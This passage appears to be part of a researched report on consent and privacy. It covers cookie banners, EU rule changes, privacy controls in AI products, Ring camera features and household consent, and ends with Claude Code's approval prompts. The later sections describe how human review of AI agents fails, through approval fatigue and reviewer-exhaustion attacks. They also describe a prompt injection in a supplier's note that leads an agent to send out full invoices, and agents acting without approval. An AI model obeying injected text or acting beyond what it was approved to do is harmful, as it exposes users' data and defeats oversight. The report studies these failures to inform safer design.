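The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, tested how many choices a banner offered and whether it nudged people to accept. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with a box for each. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave the researchers data from 2,000 sites for comparison. The table shows how many people accepted everything, as a percentage of those who either accepted or declined everything.

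| Where people saw the banner | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| The German-language website | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| Websites using Cookiebot | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The percentages exclude everyone who ignored the banner, which was most people on the German-language site. The 0.16% figure for that site is two people out of 1,239. The Cookiebot figures cover about three million decisions, but the website owners chose the banner design, so other differences between their sites may explain part of the gap.

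Empty boxes understate how many people are willing to accept tracking, much as pre-ticked boxes overstate it. When the banner had only an "accept" and a "decline" button, formatted alike, more visitors accepted than declined. Some people apparently don't mind cookies enough to refuse them but won't tick five boxes to accept them. Leaving the boxes empty still makes sense, because someone who ignores them isn't tracked.

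In the third experiment, saying that the site "collects your data" instead of "uses cookies" made only a small difference, and adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect on how many people responded.

Visitors could also take a short survey, and 110 did. Of the 94 who said what they thought would happen if they declined cookies, 28 expected to lose access to the website and 12 expected it to carry on as if they had accepted. With so few responses, these shares may be far from typical. Still, anyone who believes that refusing will lose them access or change nothing is not choosing freely, even if the banner follows every rule.

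### What websites offered

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK, then still in the EU, for banners from the five most widely used suppliers, and were able to analyze 680. They checked whether visitors had to do something to consent, whether rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the websites met all three conditions. About a third counted actions such as scrolling, or simply visiting the site, as consent. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56.2% used preticked boxes, which the GDPR had expressly ruled out more than a year before.

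These are minimum requirements, so full compliance was probably rarer still. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) summarizes a manual check of 300 news websites that found dark patterns in the consent notices of 297.

Nouwens and colleagues also tested how such designs affect people's answers. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that inserted banners into the websites they visited during ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page of the banner raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing a list of purposes or companies on that page lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 points. Blocking the webpage made no difference to the acceptance rate among people who answered the banner.

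People consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 responses (1.3%). In the rest, they accepted or rejected everything, submitted the banner's preset choices, or gave no answer. The law requires specific consent, but people rarely gave it, even when the banner allowed them to.

The researchers then showed participants a chart of their own choices, which nobody had done for the MIT students. Of the 30 people whose reactions they report, 11 disagreed to some extent that those choices matched their ideal settings. Only the five who had always accepted or always refused agreed without reservation. Participants most often blamed the design of the banners, and some complained about how often the banners appeared. The sample was small. Participants were young and well educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so the general public would probably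 have done worse.

### The EU's plans for fewer banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people state a preference once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to respect it. Websites would also have to wait six months after a refusal before asking again. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the Council, which represents national governments, removed the browser preference from the version it agreed on October 21, 2026. The Council's text keeps the existing consent rule but exempts six purposes, including measuring advertisements that depend only on the page being read, and cuts the wait to four months.

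Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany and France had opposed the browser signal because they feared it would hurt European businesses. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that nineteen digital rights groups wanted to keep the Commission's version and wrote to lawmakers in September. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate.

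The four-month wait would reduce repeated asking. If a person has, as before, a 5% chance of giving in to each request, a website that asks weekly would get consent within a year about 93% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵²), and one that asks three times a year would get it about 14% of the time. But the wait applies to each website separately, so someone who regularly visits 100 websites and always refuses could still face 300 requests a year. A browser signal could have replaced nearly all of them with one decision.

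Another part of the Council's text, which may matter more to people with household agents, states that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. If the text becomes law, a company could more easily justify using a family's conversations without asking, and the family would have to find out and object.

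### Three arguments against relying on notices

In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that a typical American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Hardly anyone would gain enough from the reading to justify the time, so sensible people skip it and consent without the information. Nouwens and colleagues found that the problem remained in 2019. On websites that described the companies receiving visitors' data, those descriptions alone averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

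Few people read privacy notices or the terms of their mortgage. They may still understand enough to meet a lenient standard of consent if they rely on a company's reputation, or on journalists and regulators who do read the documents. This defense of notices is fair when someone deals with a few well-known companies, but it is much weaker for the websites in the 2019 scan, where the median list of data recipients had 315 names.

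Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that even someone who read every privacy notice would struggle. People deal with too many companies to weigh each one's practices, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless to share. Kochar and colleagues demonstrated this with a system in which a user runs eight ordinary searches, including one about side effects of the diabetes drug metformin and one about food benefits. From these, the system assembles a profile of the user's health, mental health, money, housing and job status, without giving the user a chance to refuse it.

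A company could solve part of this by asking people about the profile it infers as well as the data it collects. In a second run of the same demonstration, the system does not save inferences about a user who has opted out of them, and the search results stay the same. This works inside one company, but when several companies each hold some of the data, they may all be unaware of what the combined data would reveal.

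Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2009 that a notice short enough for people to read leaves out details that might change their minds, such as which companies receive the data and what they do with it, while a complete notice is too long and technical for most readers. The usual compromise is a summary with a link to the full text, but users never went past the first page in 93.1% of the interactions in the browser-extension experiment.

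A privacy notice is hardest to keep both short and accurate when the company's practices are complicated. "We delete your recordings within a day and share them with nobody" is short and, if the company does what it promises, accurate. A company with complicated practices could simplify those instead of the notice, but it has little reason to while the law accepts a long notice.

### When an agent chooses who gets the data

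AI agents could reduce the problem of long privacy notices. A language model can read 8,000 words in seconds and point out the clause that would surprise its user. How far to trust that advice depends on who supplies the model, since a company that profits from data has a conflict of interest when its agent summarizes the company's privacy policy.

Agents that browse the web will also encounter cookie banners. If an agent presses "accept all" to reach a page, it is hard to call this an expression of the user's wishes, which the GDPR's definition of consent requires. Kochar and colleagues propose a scheme in which agents may not express privacy preferences on a user's behalf at all. A better rule might let agents refuse but not accept, because a wrong refusal usually does the user little harm and is easy to reverse.

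The conflict between readable and accurate notices gets worse with AI agents. A website's operator knows which companies it sends data to, even if the list is long. When a user asks an agent to book a trip, the agent may read her calendar and hand the job to a travel company's agent, which then passes her name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user typically knows only the first agent. The company that made it could not have listed the hotel as a recipient when she signed up, because nobody had chosen the hotel yet. If applied strictly, the EU's requirement to name recipients would mean that the agent has to stop and ask her about each new one.

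An agent's capabilities may also change after the user has agreed. In another demonstration, someone signs up for a productivity assistant that can search the web and open files. Six months later, an update adds one tool that sends email and another that tracks the user's behavior. A consent check keeps both tools off until the user approves them, but without it the assistant can use them immediately, as if the original consent covered them. In a travel-booking demonstration, four of six actions went ahead without the user's approval when the platform's default settings counted as consent. The researchers designed these examples to show what can go wrong, so they are not evidence of how often it does.

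Solove's concern about combined data probably grows the most. Several chatbot providers already build long-term profiles from people's conversations, according to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*. A household agent can add purchases, appointments and the hours when nobody is home. It also decides what to look up for each task, so neither the user nor the company can predict which facts it will combine.

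### The choices AI products offered in 2026

In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues examined which privacy choices AI companies give their users. They started with 22 large technology and AI companies, 18 of which offered the public a total of 30 assistants or agent-building tools. They used a language model to find the relevant policies and help pages, checked every page themselves, and counted 788 settings and actions that limit what a company or its AI may do.

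Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied let users opt out of the sale or sharing of their data for advertising. Seven of 29 let them refuse the use of their data for analytics or product improvement. Six of 30 let them stop people who work for the company from reading their conversations or reviewing what the agent did. This last choice matters for someone who asks Muse to make a phone call without knowing that a contractor might place it.

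Some of the other 15 products may have no switch because they never share data with advertisers, so the advertising figure does not show how many share it against their users' wishes. The researchers counted only the controls that companies document and did not test whether they work. They viewed the pages from the United States, so they may have missed choices available elsewhere, and they could not see some settings that require a login. They think companies should collect only what a task needs unless the user has shown informed consent to more, and their list of desirable controls reflects this.

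Only 40% of the settings and actions came with a statement of what happens if the user does nothing, a less prominent result that may be the most important one for default acceptance. For choices that users have to request from the company, the figure was 19%. Someone who leaves a setting alone cannot have given informed consent to the default if the company never says what the default is. This would be one of the easiest problems to fix.

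Opt-outs can be hard to use. Sherman and Kraczon's report (copy held by the Vermont Legislature, 2026) examined the opt-out processes of 38 companies and found at least eight manipulative designs, including preselected boxes and a requirement to submit several forms. Labels can also mislead. 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI, in reply to the report, said it does not sell user data but acknowledged sharing limited data with marketing partners for targeted advertising. A user who looked only for a way to stop the sale of her data could easily miss this sharing.

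### What consent rules still achieve

A right to refuse can be valuable even when consent banners are bad. The privacy group noyb argues that companies should have to ask each person or leave them alone, and it blames manipulative design for making the requests so annoying. People use the right when they get the chance. In the browser-extension experiment, users rejected everything in 34.1% of all responses, although some of the banners had no "reject all" button on the first page. A rule that treats continued use as agreement would not have counted those refusals.

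Consent rules also set the burden of proof. When Jason Aten and Meta disagreed about whether he had let Muse read his messages, neither had published a record that could settle it. If Meta had been relying on consent under the GDPR, it would have needed evidence that Aten agreed. Without that evidence, it would have been in breach even if his memory was at fault. This gives companies a reason to keep good records and to ask for consent in a way they can later defend. Regulators can also penalize companies for how they ask. *Cookiescanner* (2023) describes a case in which France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept.

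There is good evidence that weak enforcement explains many of the bad banners. Four of the five suppliers in the 2019 scan had at least some customers whose banners met all three basic conditions, so their technology allowed it. Nouwens and colleagues suggested that regulators could require suppliers to offer only lawful designs, which would correct thousands of websites at once. Browser signals in the United States are also encouraging. Two early systems, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track, failed because nobody had to obey them. Their successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California, and attorneys general in three states have brought cases over it. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

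Better enforcement would improve some conditions of consent more than others. It can make consent freer by putting a "reject all" button on every banner, but people would still not have time to read about 315 companies, and even a lawful banner would interrupt someone trying to read a recipe. For agents, regulators could require a clear choice about advertising or human review, since a company knows at setup whether it does these things, but they could not get an equally clear description of everything the agent will later do.

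Enforcement may also be harder in the home. Nouwens and colleagues found the unlawful banners with a program that visited public web pages over three days. A household agent asks for permission in private, perhaps aloud, and may word the request differently for each person. Regulators could set up test accounts, refuse everything the agent asks for, and see how it responds. This would be better than demanding the company's logs, which would include what people said at home.

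## Ring cameras: household members, visitors and neighbours who were not asked

A doorbell camera films couriers, guests and neighbours, but only its owner sees the settings, whereas a cookie banner is shown to the person whose data the website wants. Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, has added two AI features that make this problem worse. Search Party scans owners' footage for lost dogs, and Familiar Faces recognises people who come to the door. Neither is fully an agent, but Alexa+ already works with Ring cameras, and household agents raise the same problem of one person agreeing on behalf of everyone else.

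### How Search Party works

A search starts when someone reports a missing dog in Ring's app. Ring's software then checks saved video from outdoor cameras near the dog's home. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert with a photo of the dog and the footage, and can ignore the alert or share the footage. According to Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood*, people without a Ring device can start a search, but the software can search only subscribers' cameras, because only subscribers have saved video. Search Party also includes Fire Watch, which looks for smoke and flames when Watch Duty, a nonprofit that tracks wildfires, reports a fire nearby.

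Reports conflict on whether owners have to opt in, probably because searching footage and sharing it are separate steps. Ring promises that "nothing is shared automatically", but Consumer Reports confirms that searching is on by default and that Ring does not ask permission for each search. Ring's FAQ includes instructions on how to "opt out". The table draws on these pages and on Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*, and adds Familiar Faces for comparison.

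| Feature | If the owner does nothing | What needs a further choice |
|---|---|---|
| Search for lost dogs | Ring searches saved video from outdoor cameras | Sharing a clip, each time |
| Fire Watch | Subscribers' outdoor cameras look for smoke and flames during a reported fire | Sending snapshots to Watch Duty, for each fire and for 24 hours at a time |
| Familiar Faces | No face recognition | Turning it on, after which Ring scans everyone who comes into view |

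Ring emailed customers about Search Party and said they could "always turn off" the feature, according to T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs*. As with Alexa+, an owner who missed the email takes part anyway.

Only the account owner can change these settings. Someone else in the household with shared access can send a clip to the neighbors but cannot stop Ring from searching the footage. The people in the clip have no say either. The software may look only for dogs, but the neighbors can see everything in a shared clip. If a child was walking past the dog, the camera's owner could post the child's picture to the neighborhood with one tap.

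### The Super Bowl backlash

Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl in February 2026, to an audience of nearly 125 million, according to DW. In the 30-second ad, a network of cameras finds a family's lost dog. Many viewers called it sinister and wondered whether Ring would use the same network to track people, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that Ring could combine neighborhood searches with the face recognition it already offers. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026) wrote to Ring with concerns about mass surveillance and the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

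Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, spent the week after the ad defending the feature in interviews. According to Newser's *Leaked Ring Email*, he insisted that Ring was not quietly stockpiling video and said it stores none for owners without a subscription. Ring also says Search Party does not identify people and can search only the area around the pet owner's home. It claims to have helped reunite more than one dog a day with its family.

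These limits and this benefit are real, but the critics were mostly worried about what Ring might do next. Newser also reports that a leaked company email suggested Search Party was for more than dogs. That proves little by itself, since the feature already looks for fires. Still, owners who left the dog search on have agreed at most to a search for dogs, and Ring should ask them again before it searches for people.

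In the same week, Ring canceled a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which operates license-plate readers for police departments and other customers. The partnership would have let owners share footage in response to police requests. Ring said the work would have taken more time and resources than it expected. The partnership never launched and was not part of Search Party, so canceling it did not change how Search Party works.

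### Familiar Faces and the people at the door

Ring launched Familiar Faces in the US in December 2025. When an owner turns it on, the software converts each face it detects into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. The owner can name up to 50 people, so an alert might read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door". A parent at work may be glad to know that Chris came home. But to recognise Chris, the software has to scan everyone else's face too.

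Ring (2025) told EFF that it processes facial data in the cloud, although some news coverage suggested that the data stays on the camera. It also said that it encrypts the data, does not use it to train its algorithms, and deletes it when an owner deletes a profile. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026), Ring removes an unnamed person's profile after 30 days without recognising that person. A courier who comes every week could therefore stay in the system for much longer than 30 days.

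Ring recommends that owners tell the people whose faces they save, and warns that some laws require visitors' explicit consent. SmarterArticles points out that an owner can ask a sister or a regular babysitter, but not a courier who has yet to arrive. The office of Senator Ed Markey, who questioned Amazon about Familiar Faces, said that delivery drivers might have to make separate requests at "hundreds or thousands of homes" to have their data deleted. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If one home in fifty used Familiar Faces, a driver making 150 stops would encounter three such cameras a day, or up to 750 in a year of 250 working days if the route kept changing.

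Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in June. In his complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), he alleges that Ring collected his facial data without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives, and he seeks damages on behalf of millions of others. He also argues that Ring could follow strict biometric laws everywhere, since it already withholds the feature in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint, and the case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, according to Hagens Berman, one of their law firms.

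Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that general state laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorize (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The second argument is serious, because other states could have copied Illinois's law and most have not. The first is harder for bystanders to answer, because the company and the camera's owner hold the records that would prove a scan. Eight Virginia residents who sued Google over a similar feature on its Nest cameras say that Google made this information "virtually impossible" for them to obtain.

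*Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that a judge has combined that lawsuit with two others as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation* and that Google's response was due on December 1. By early November, no court had found either company liable or allowed any of the cases to proceed as a class action.

### Six parts of consent

*More than just informed* (Chiang, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested which failures of consent bother people most when a smart-home device collects data about someone other than its owner. The 360 participants resembled US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. Each read three of six short stories, such as one about doorbells that film a delivery driver, and rated the data collection from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 7 (totally acceptable). They then learned that one of six facets of consent was missing and rated the data collection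 again. The average rating fell from 4.44 to 3.67, although 58% of individual ratings stayed the same.

| Facet | What participants learned about the bystander | Average fall in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Felt pressured into being around the device | 1.4 |
| Informed | Did not know about the data collection | 0.9 |
| Enthusiastic | Was not enthusiastic about being around the device | 0.8 |
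| Unburdensome | Would find it very hard to stop the data collection | 0.6 |
| Revertible | Could not delete the data | 0.4 |
| Specific | Could not specify details such as what the device would record | 0.4 |

Chiang and colleagues report the first and last figures directly, and the other four follow from their regression results.

Pressure probably mattered most because it makes the other facets much less useful. A cleaner may know what a camera records and still be unable to object if she needs the job. One participant lowered a rating from 6 to 2 after learning that a plumber had felt pressured to be around a smart speaker, and said this was simply wrong.

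Surprise may account for some of the difference. Participants who had already assumed that nobody told the bystander about the device had no reason to change their rating when they learned this. When the researchers asked directly how important each facet was, participants agreed most strongly with the statements about being informed. In their own lives, 48% said that nobody had informed them about data collection by someone else's device, while 9% had felt pressured to be around one. Better notices would therefore help many people, but not those who know about a device and can't risk objecting.

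Most participants (78%) held the device's owner very responsible for obtaining consent, usually because owners decide what to buy and where to put it. Only 3% held the bystander very responsible. Participants were divided about manufacturers, with 28% calling them very responsible and 32% not responsible at all. Holding the owner responsible makes sense when someone puts a camera beside a guest's bed, but less so when a company turns on a new search feature after the sale or when the owner can't contact the people the camera films.

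### People inside the home

Stories about a spouse or next-door neighbor lowered ratings by about 0.7 points more than stories about guests and workers. This may be partly because one guest story involved a bedside camera, which participants had initially rated so low that the score could not fall much further. The biggest drop, 1.5 points, came in a story about a newlywed who worked from home in a living room where her spouse had installed a motion sensor.

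The account holder's "yes" is weak evidence of what everyone else at home wants. If three adults each independently had a 70% chance of agreeing to a feature, all three would agree in only 34% of homes (0.7³). People who live together probably agree more often than that, but a company that records one answer per account cannot tell whether they do.

A partner who refuses usually faces an argument. The account holder can make decisions about shared equipment but cannot consent for another competent adult to an agent that reads her messages or tracks when she comes home. If her partner is abusive, refusing may put her in danger. Chiang and colleagues cite reports of abusers using smart-home devices against the people they live with. An agent could make this easier, because an abuser could ask it when his partner left and who came to the door instead of watching hours of video. He might also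 misuse Search Party by reporting as lost a dog she took when she fled, though this would work only if she was still near his home.

Requiring both partners to press "allow" would not solve this, because a frightened person will press it. Refusing could also put her in danger if the account holder can see her refusal. Everyone who lives with an agent should be able to find out who can watch or control what, and to disconnect their own accounts without the agent alerting anyone else.

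Guests who object to a device risk awkwardness, or perhaps losing the visit. A host can't consent for them but can easily tell them about a device before they come, or turn it off while they are there, as Chiang and colleagues suggest. Many guests would find it easier to accept an offer to switch off a speaker than to ask the host to do it.

A tenant who objects to a landlord's camera or smart lock may have to find another home. A landlord can reasonably decide to put a camera at a shared entrance, but whether to allow one inside the apartment is up to the people who live there. If the landlord holds the account for an outdoor Ring camera, the tenants cannot turn off Search Party themselves.

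Care and domestic workers may lose their income if they refuse. Half of the participants who had done domestic work, including plumbers and delivery workers, had encountered smart-home devices on the job. One participant thought that a plumber who minded being heard should find another line of work. An employer may fairly make a front-door camera a condition of the job if the worker knows about it before accepting. But the employer has no right to consent on a nanny's behalf to a face profile or to an agent that summarizes her phone calls. Live-in workers also need some rooms where no device records them, because the employer's house is their home.

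The person receiving care may not have chosen the device either. A son who sets up an agent for his elderly mother should ask her, unless she can no longer make the decision and he has the authority to make it for her.

### What parents and teenagers asked for

Parents can consent to many things on behalf of a young child, as they do in medicine, because the child cannot yet judge such things and the parent is supposed to act for the child's benefit. This authority weakens as the child grows up. A 15-year-old can understand why she might not want an agent to read her messages, but she cannot move out to avoid it.

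Wen, Liu and Yao (2025), in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, asked 13 pairs of parents and children aged 13 to 15 what they would want from household agents. They interviewed parent and child separately, then brought them together a week later for a two-hour session to design agents and rules for sharing data. The families imagined a household manager, a tutor and a family therapist, with limits on what each could pass to the others, and didn't want one agent that watched over everybody. The children also wanted a say in what their parents would learn.

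The families' examples show why these limits are needed. One mother wanted an alert if her child used her shopping account to buy beer. A 15-year-old girl liked the idea of talking to an AI about messages from friends, because she sometimes found them hard to discuss with her parents. She would have little reason to confide in an agent that might also report to her parents. Wen and colleagues propose that each agent keep a separate memory, ask for consent in conversation, and share information selectively. One 13-year-old boy, however, told his mother that the idea of an AI confidant was stupid.

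The study is small and used imaginary agents. Most of the parents had university degrees, and all the families were willing to discuss privacy together at length, so the study probably missed homes where one person controls the others. Earlier research that Wen and colleagues review found that parents worry more about outside threats, while children care more about privacy within the family. A company that asks only the parent for permission is therefore likely to overlook what the child minds most.

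The researchers' consent procedure would be a good model for companies. They explained the study separately to parents and children, and told the children they could decline regardless of what their parents decided. An agent could do the same for teenagers before reading their messages. It shouldn't do so for every safety setting, since a parent may have good reason to overrule a child about a stove alarm.

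### When one person's decision is enough

Households have always relied on one person to make some decisions for everyone, such as choosing the locks, signing the phone contract or hiring the cleaner, because consulting the whole family on every detail would take too long. Visitors also accept house rules they had no part in making. By the same reasoning, whoever pays for an agent may seem entitled to set it up.

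One person's decision to use an agent at home is enough when the agent handles shared matters, the others can see what it does, and anyone who dislikes what it does can get it changed without being punished for asking. Grocery orders and heating schedules usually meet these conditions. So does a doorbell that shows who is outside, because people who ring a doorbell expect someone to look at them.

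One person's decision is not enough when an agent uses someone else's messages, face or movements, or lets the account holder watch people or lock them out. Household decisions used to have narrower effects. The person who paid for the landline could not search everyone's past calls, and a neighbour who recognized Chris at the door did not send a template of his face to a company. Custom is also a poor justification for letting one person decide, because that person was often a husband whose wife had little power to object.

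Many households will still want a doorbell that recognises people they know. Ring could let owners save the faces of people who have agreed, and immediately delete every face template that doesn't match one of them. The software would still briefly scan a courier's face, but Ring would keep no record of it that she would have to find and delete.

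## Claude Code: approving each action as it comes up

Ring owners, Echo owners and Matt Robb each had one setting that covered many later events. An agent that asks before every action doesn't rely on such a setting. It asks when the details are known, so a request such as "Give your address to this buyer?" can include both the address and the buyer, which Muse's setup screen could not. Silence counts as a refusal, and a person who changes her mind can refuse the next request. In principle, this meets the conditions of informed consent much better than a standing permission does.

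Approving each action works only if people read and understand the requests. The best measurements of this come from programmers. Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands, which are typed instructions to do things such as install a program or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default setting used to require approval for every file change and command.

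### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates partly to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, someone who judges every request perfectly will approve 99.9% of them, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything without looking. The 3% that users refuse may also include few dangerous commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 65% gave an agent's misunderstanding of the task as a reason for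 stepping in, while 34% mentioned a risky command.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. These users had replaced per-action approval with a standing permission, which has the weakness that per-action approval was meant to fix.

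One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey that followed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If an agent stops asking because its user has said yes twenty times, it may be relying on approvals she gave because she was tired of being asked.

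### The planted command

Anthropic has stronger evidence from an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

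The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

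Adding the testers as a second check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at risk, which probably made them less careful, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. This doesn't change the conclusion, because even if programmers caught dangerous commands three times as often on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

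Wu and colleagues, who are independent of Anthropic, found a similar pattern in developers' own reports. Of their respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was almost as high (61%) among developers who carefully checked the code that agents wrote. Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Warning families about the risks of agents may therefore do little to make them read the prompts.

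### How much of this is fatigue

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline could come from differences between them, since those who saw many prompts may have worked differently.

Fatigue explains the fall, but not why the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands when they had just started. Many of them probably couldn't tell what a command would do, or didn't try. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports about agents and files, and problems with users' review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would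 do to the files.

This matters for the popular idea that agents should ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, and argues that the second arrangement can be less safe because the reviewer approves a harmful request late in the stream by reflex. Anthropic's figures suggest when asking less often would be safer. Suppose a filter selects which actions to ask about, the others go ahead, and the user catches 17% of the harmful requests she sees. Asking about everything catches 13.6%, so the filter has to select more than 80% of the harmful actions to do better (13.6 / 17). In long sessions, where users asked about everything catch only 5%, selecting just over 29% would be enough. People who rarely see a prompt may pay more attention than the testers did early on, which would lower both thresholds.

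Attackers can also cause fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear down human reviewers. In a home, a scammer might send messages that make the agent request approval for a dozen harmless actions before a harmful one.

### Requests people can judge

Phone users had similar trouble with permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which few Android users noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Those screens covered broad kinds of access and appeared before the app had done anything, so they resemble Muse's setup screen more than an agent's request to send a particular file.

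Hossain and colleagues tested requests closer to those a household would see. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests involving email, calendars, shared documents or purchases, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user wants the auditor to receive a file and the prompt doesn't show what is in it. The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different amount of information.

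| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers more facts. Organizing those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but chance could explain that difference. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long to answer as with the short one. They also had good reason to be suspicious, since half the requests were unsafe. Someone who has seen only harmless requests for a month will probably be less alert.

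Interrupting people helps most when they can easily check what the agent is doing. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary tasks with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Among those who saw an alert that interrupted the task, 17.2% noticed, compared with 2.7% of those who saw a fixed disclaimer. The alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in an email task, where checking took more work. A parent can quickly see whether an agent is about to write to the right teacher, but checking a week's travel bookings would mean redoing much of the agent's work.

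Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, 13 times the rate for individual actions. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, which she knows better than the effects of a particular command. It also arrives before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easy. The higher rejection rate is some evidence that people take an active part in decisions they understand.

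Programmers' rejection of plans is weaker evidence that they catch dangers. They often reject a plan because they want a better draft, and Anthropic's experiment tested dangerous commands, not dangerous plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plans for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair. Three of the six plans contained mistakes. One combined two currency trades into a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. Letting people edit helped with the currency plan but made all three correct plans slightly worse on average.

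The agent in that experiment ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes. But these mistakes were in how the agent would carry out the task, and most people find those hard to spot. A plan is more useful for showing a conflict with something the user knows. If Muse had shown Robb its plan for the keyboard sale, he would have needed no technical knowledge to reply that he was going out. The plan would still need to list the changes, such as a new pickup time, that Muse must ask him about again.

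### A year of prompts at home

Suppose a household agent asks for approval 30 times a day, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the family spots harmful requests as often as Anthropic's testers did. These are assumptions, since the available experiments did not take place in homes. The family would get 10,950 requests a year, about 11 of them harmful, and would approve about 9 of those 11.

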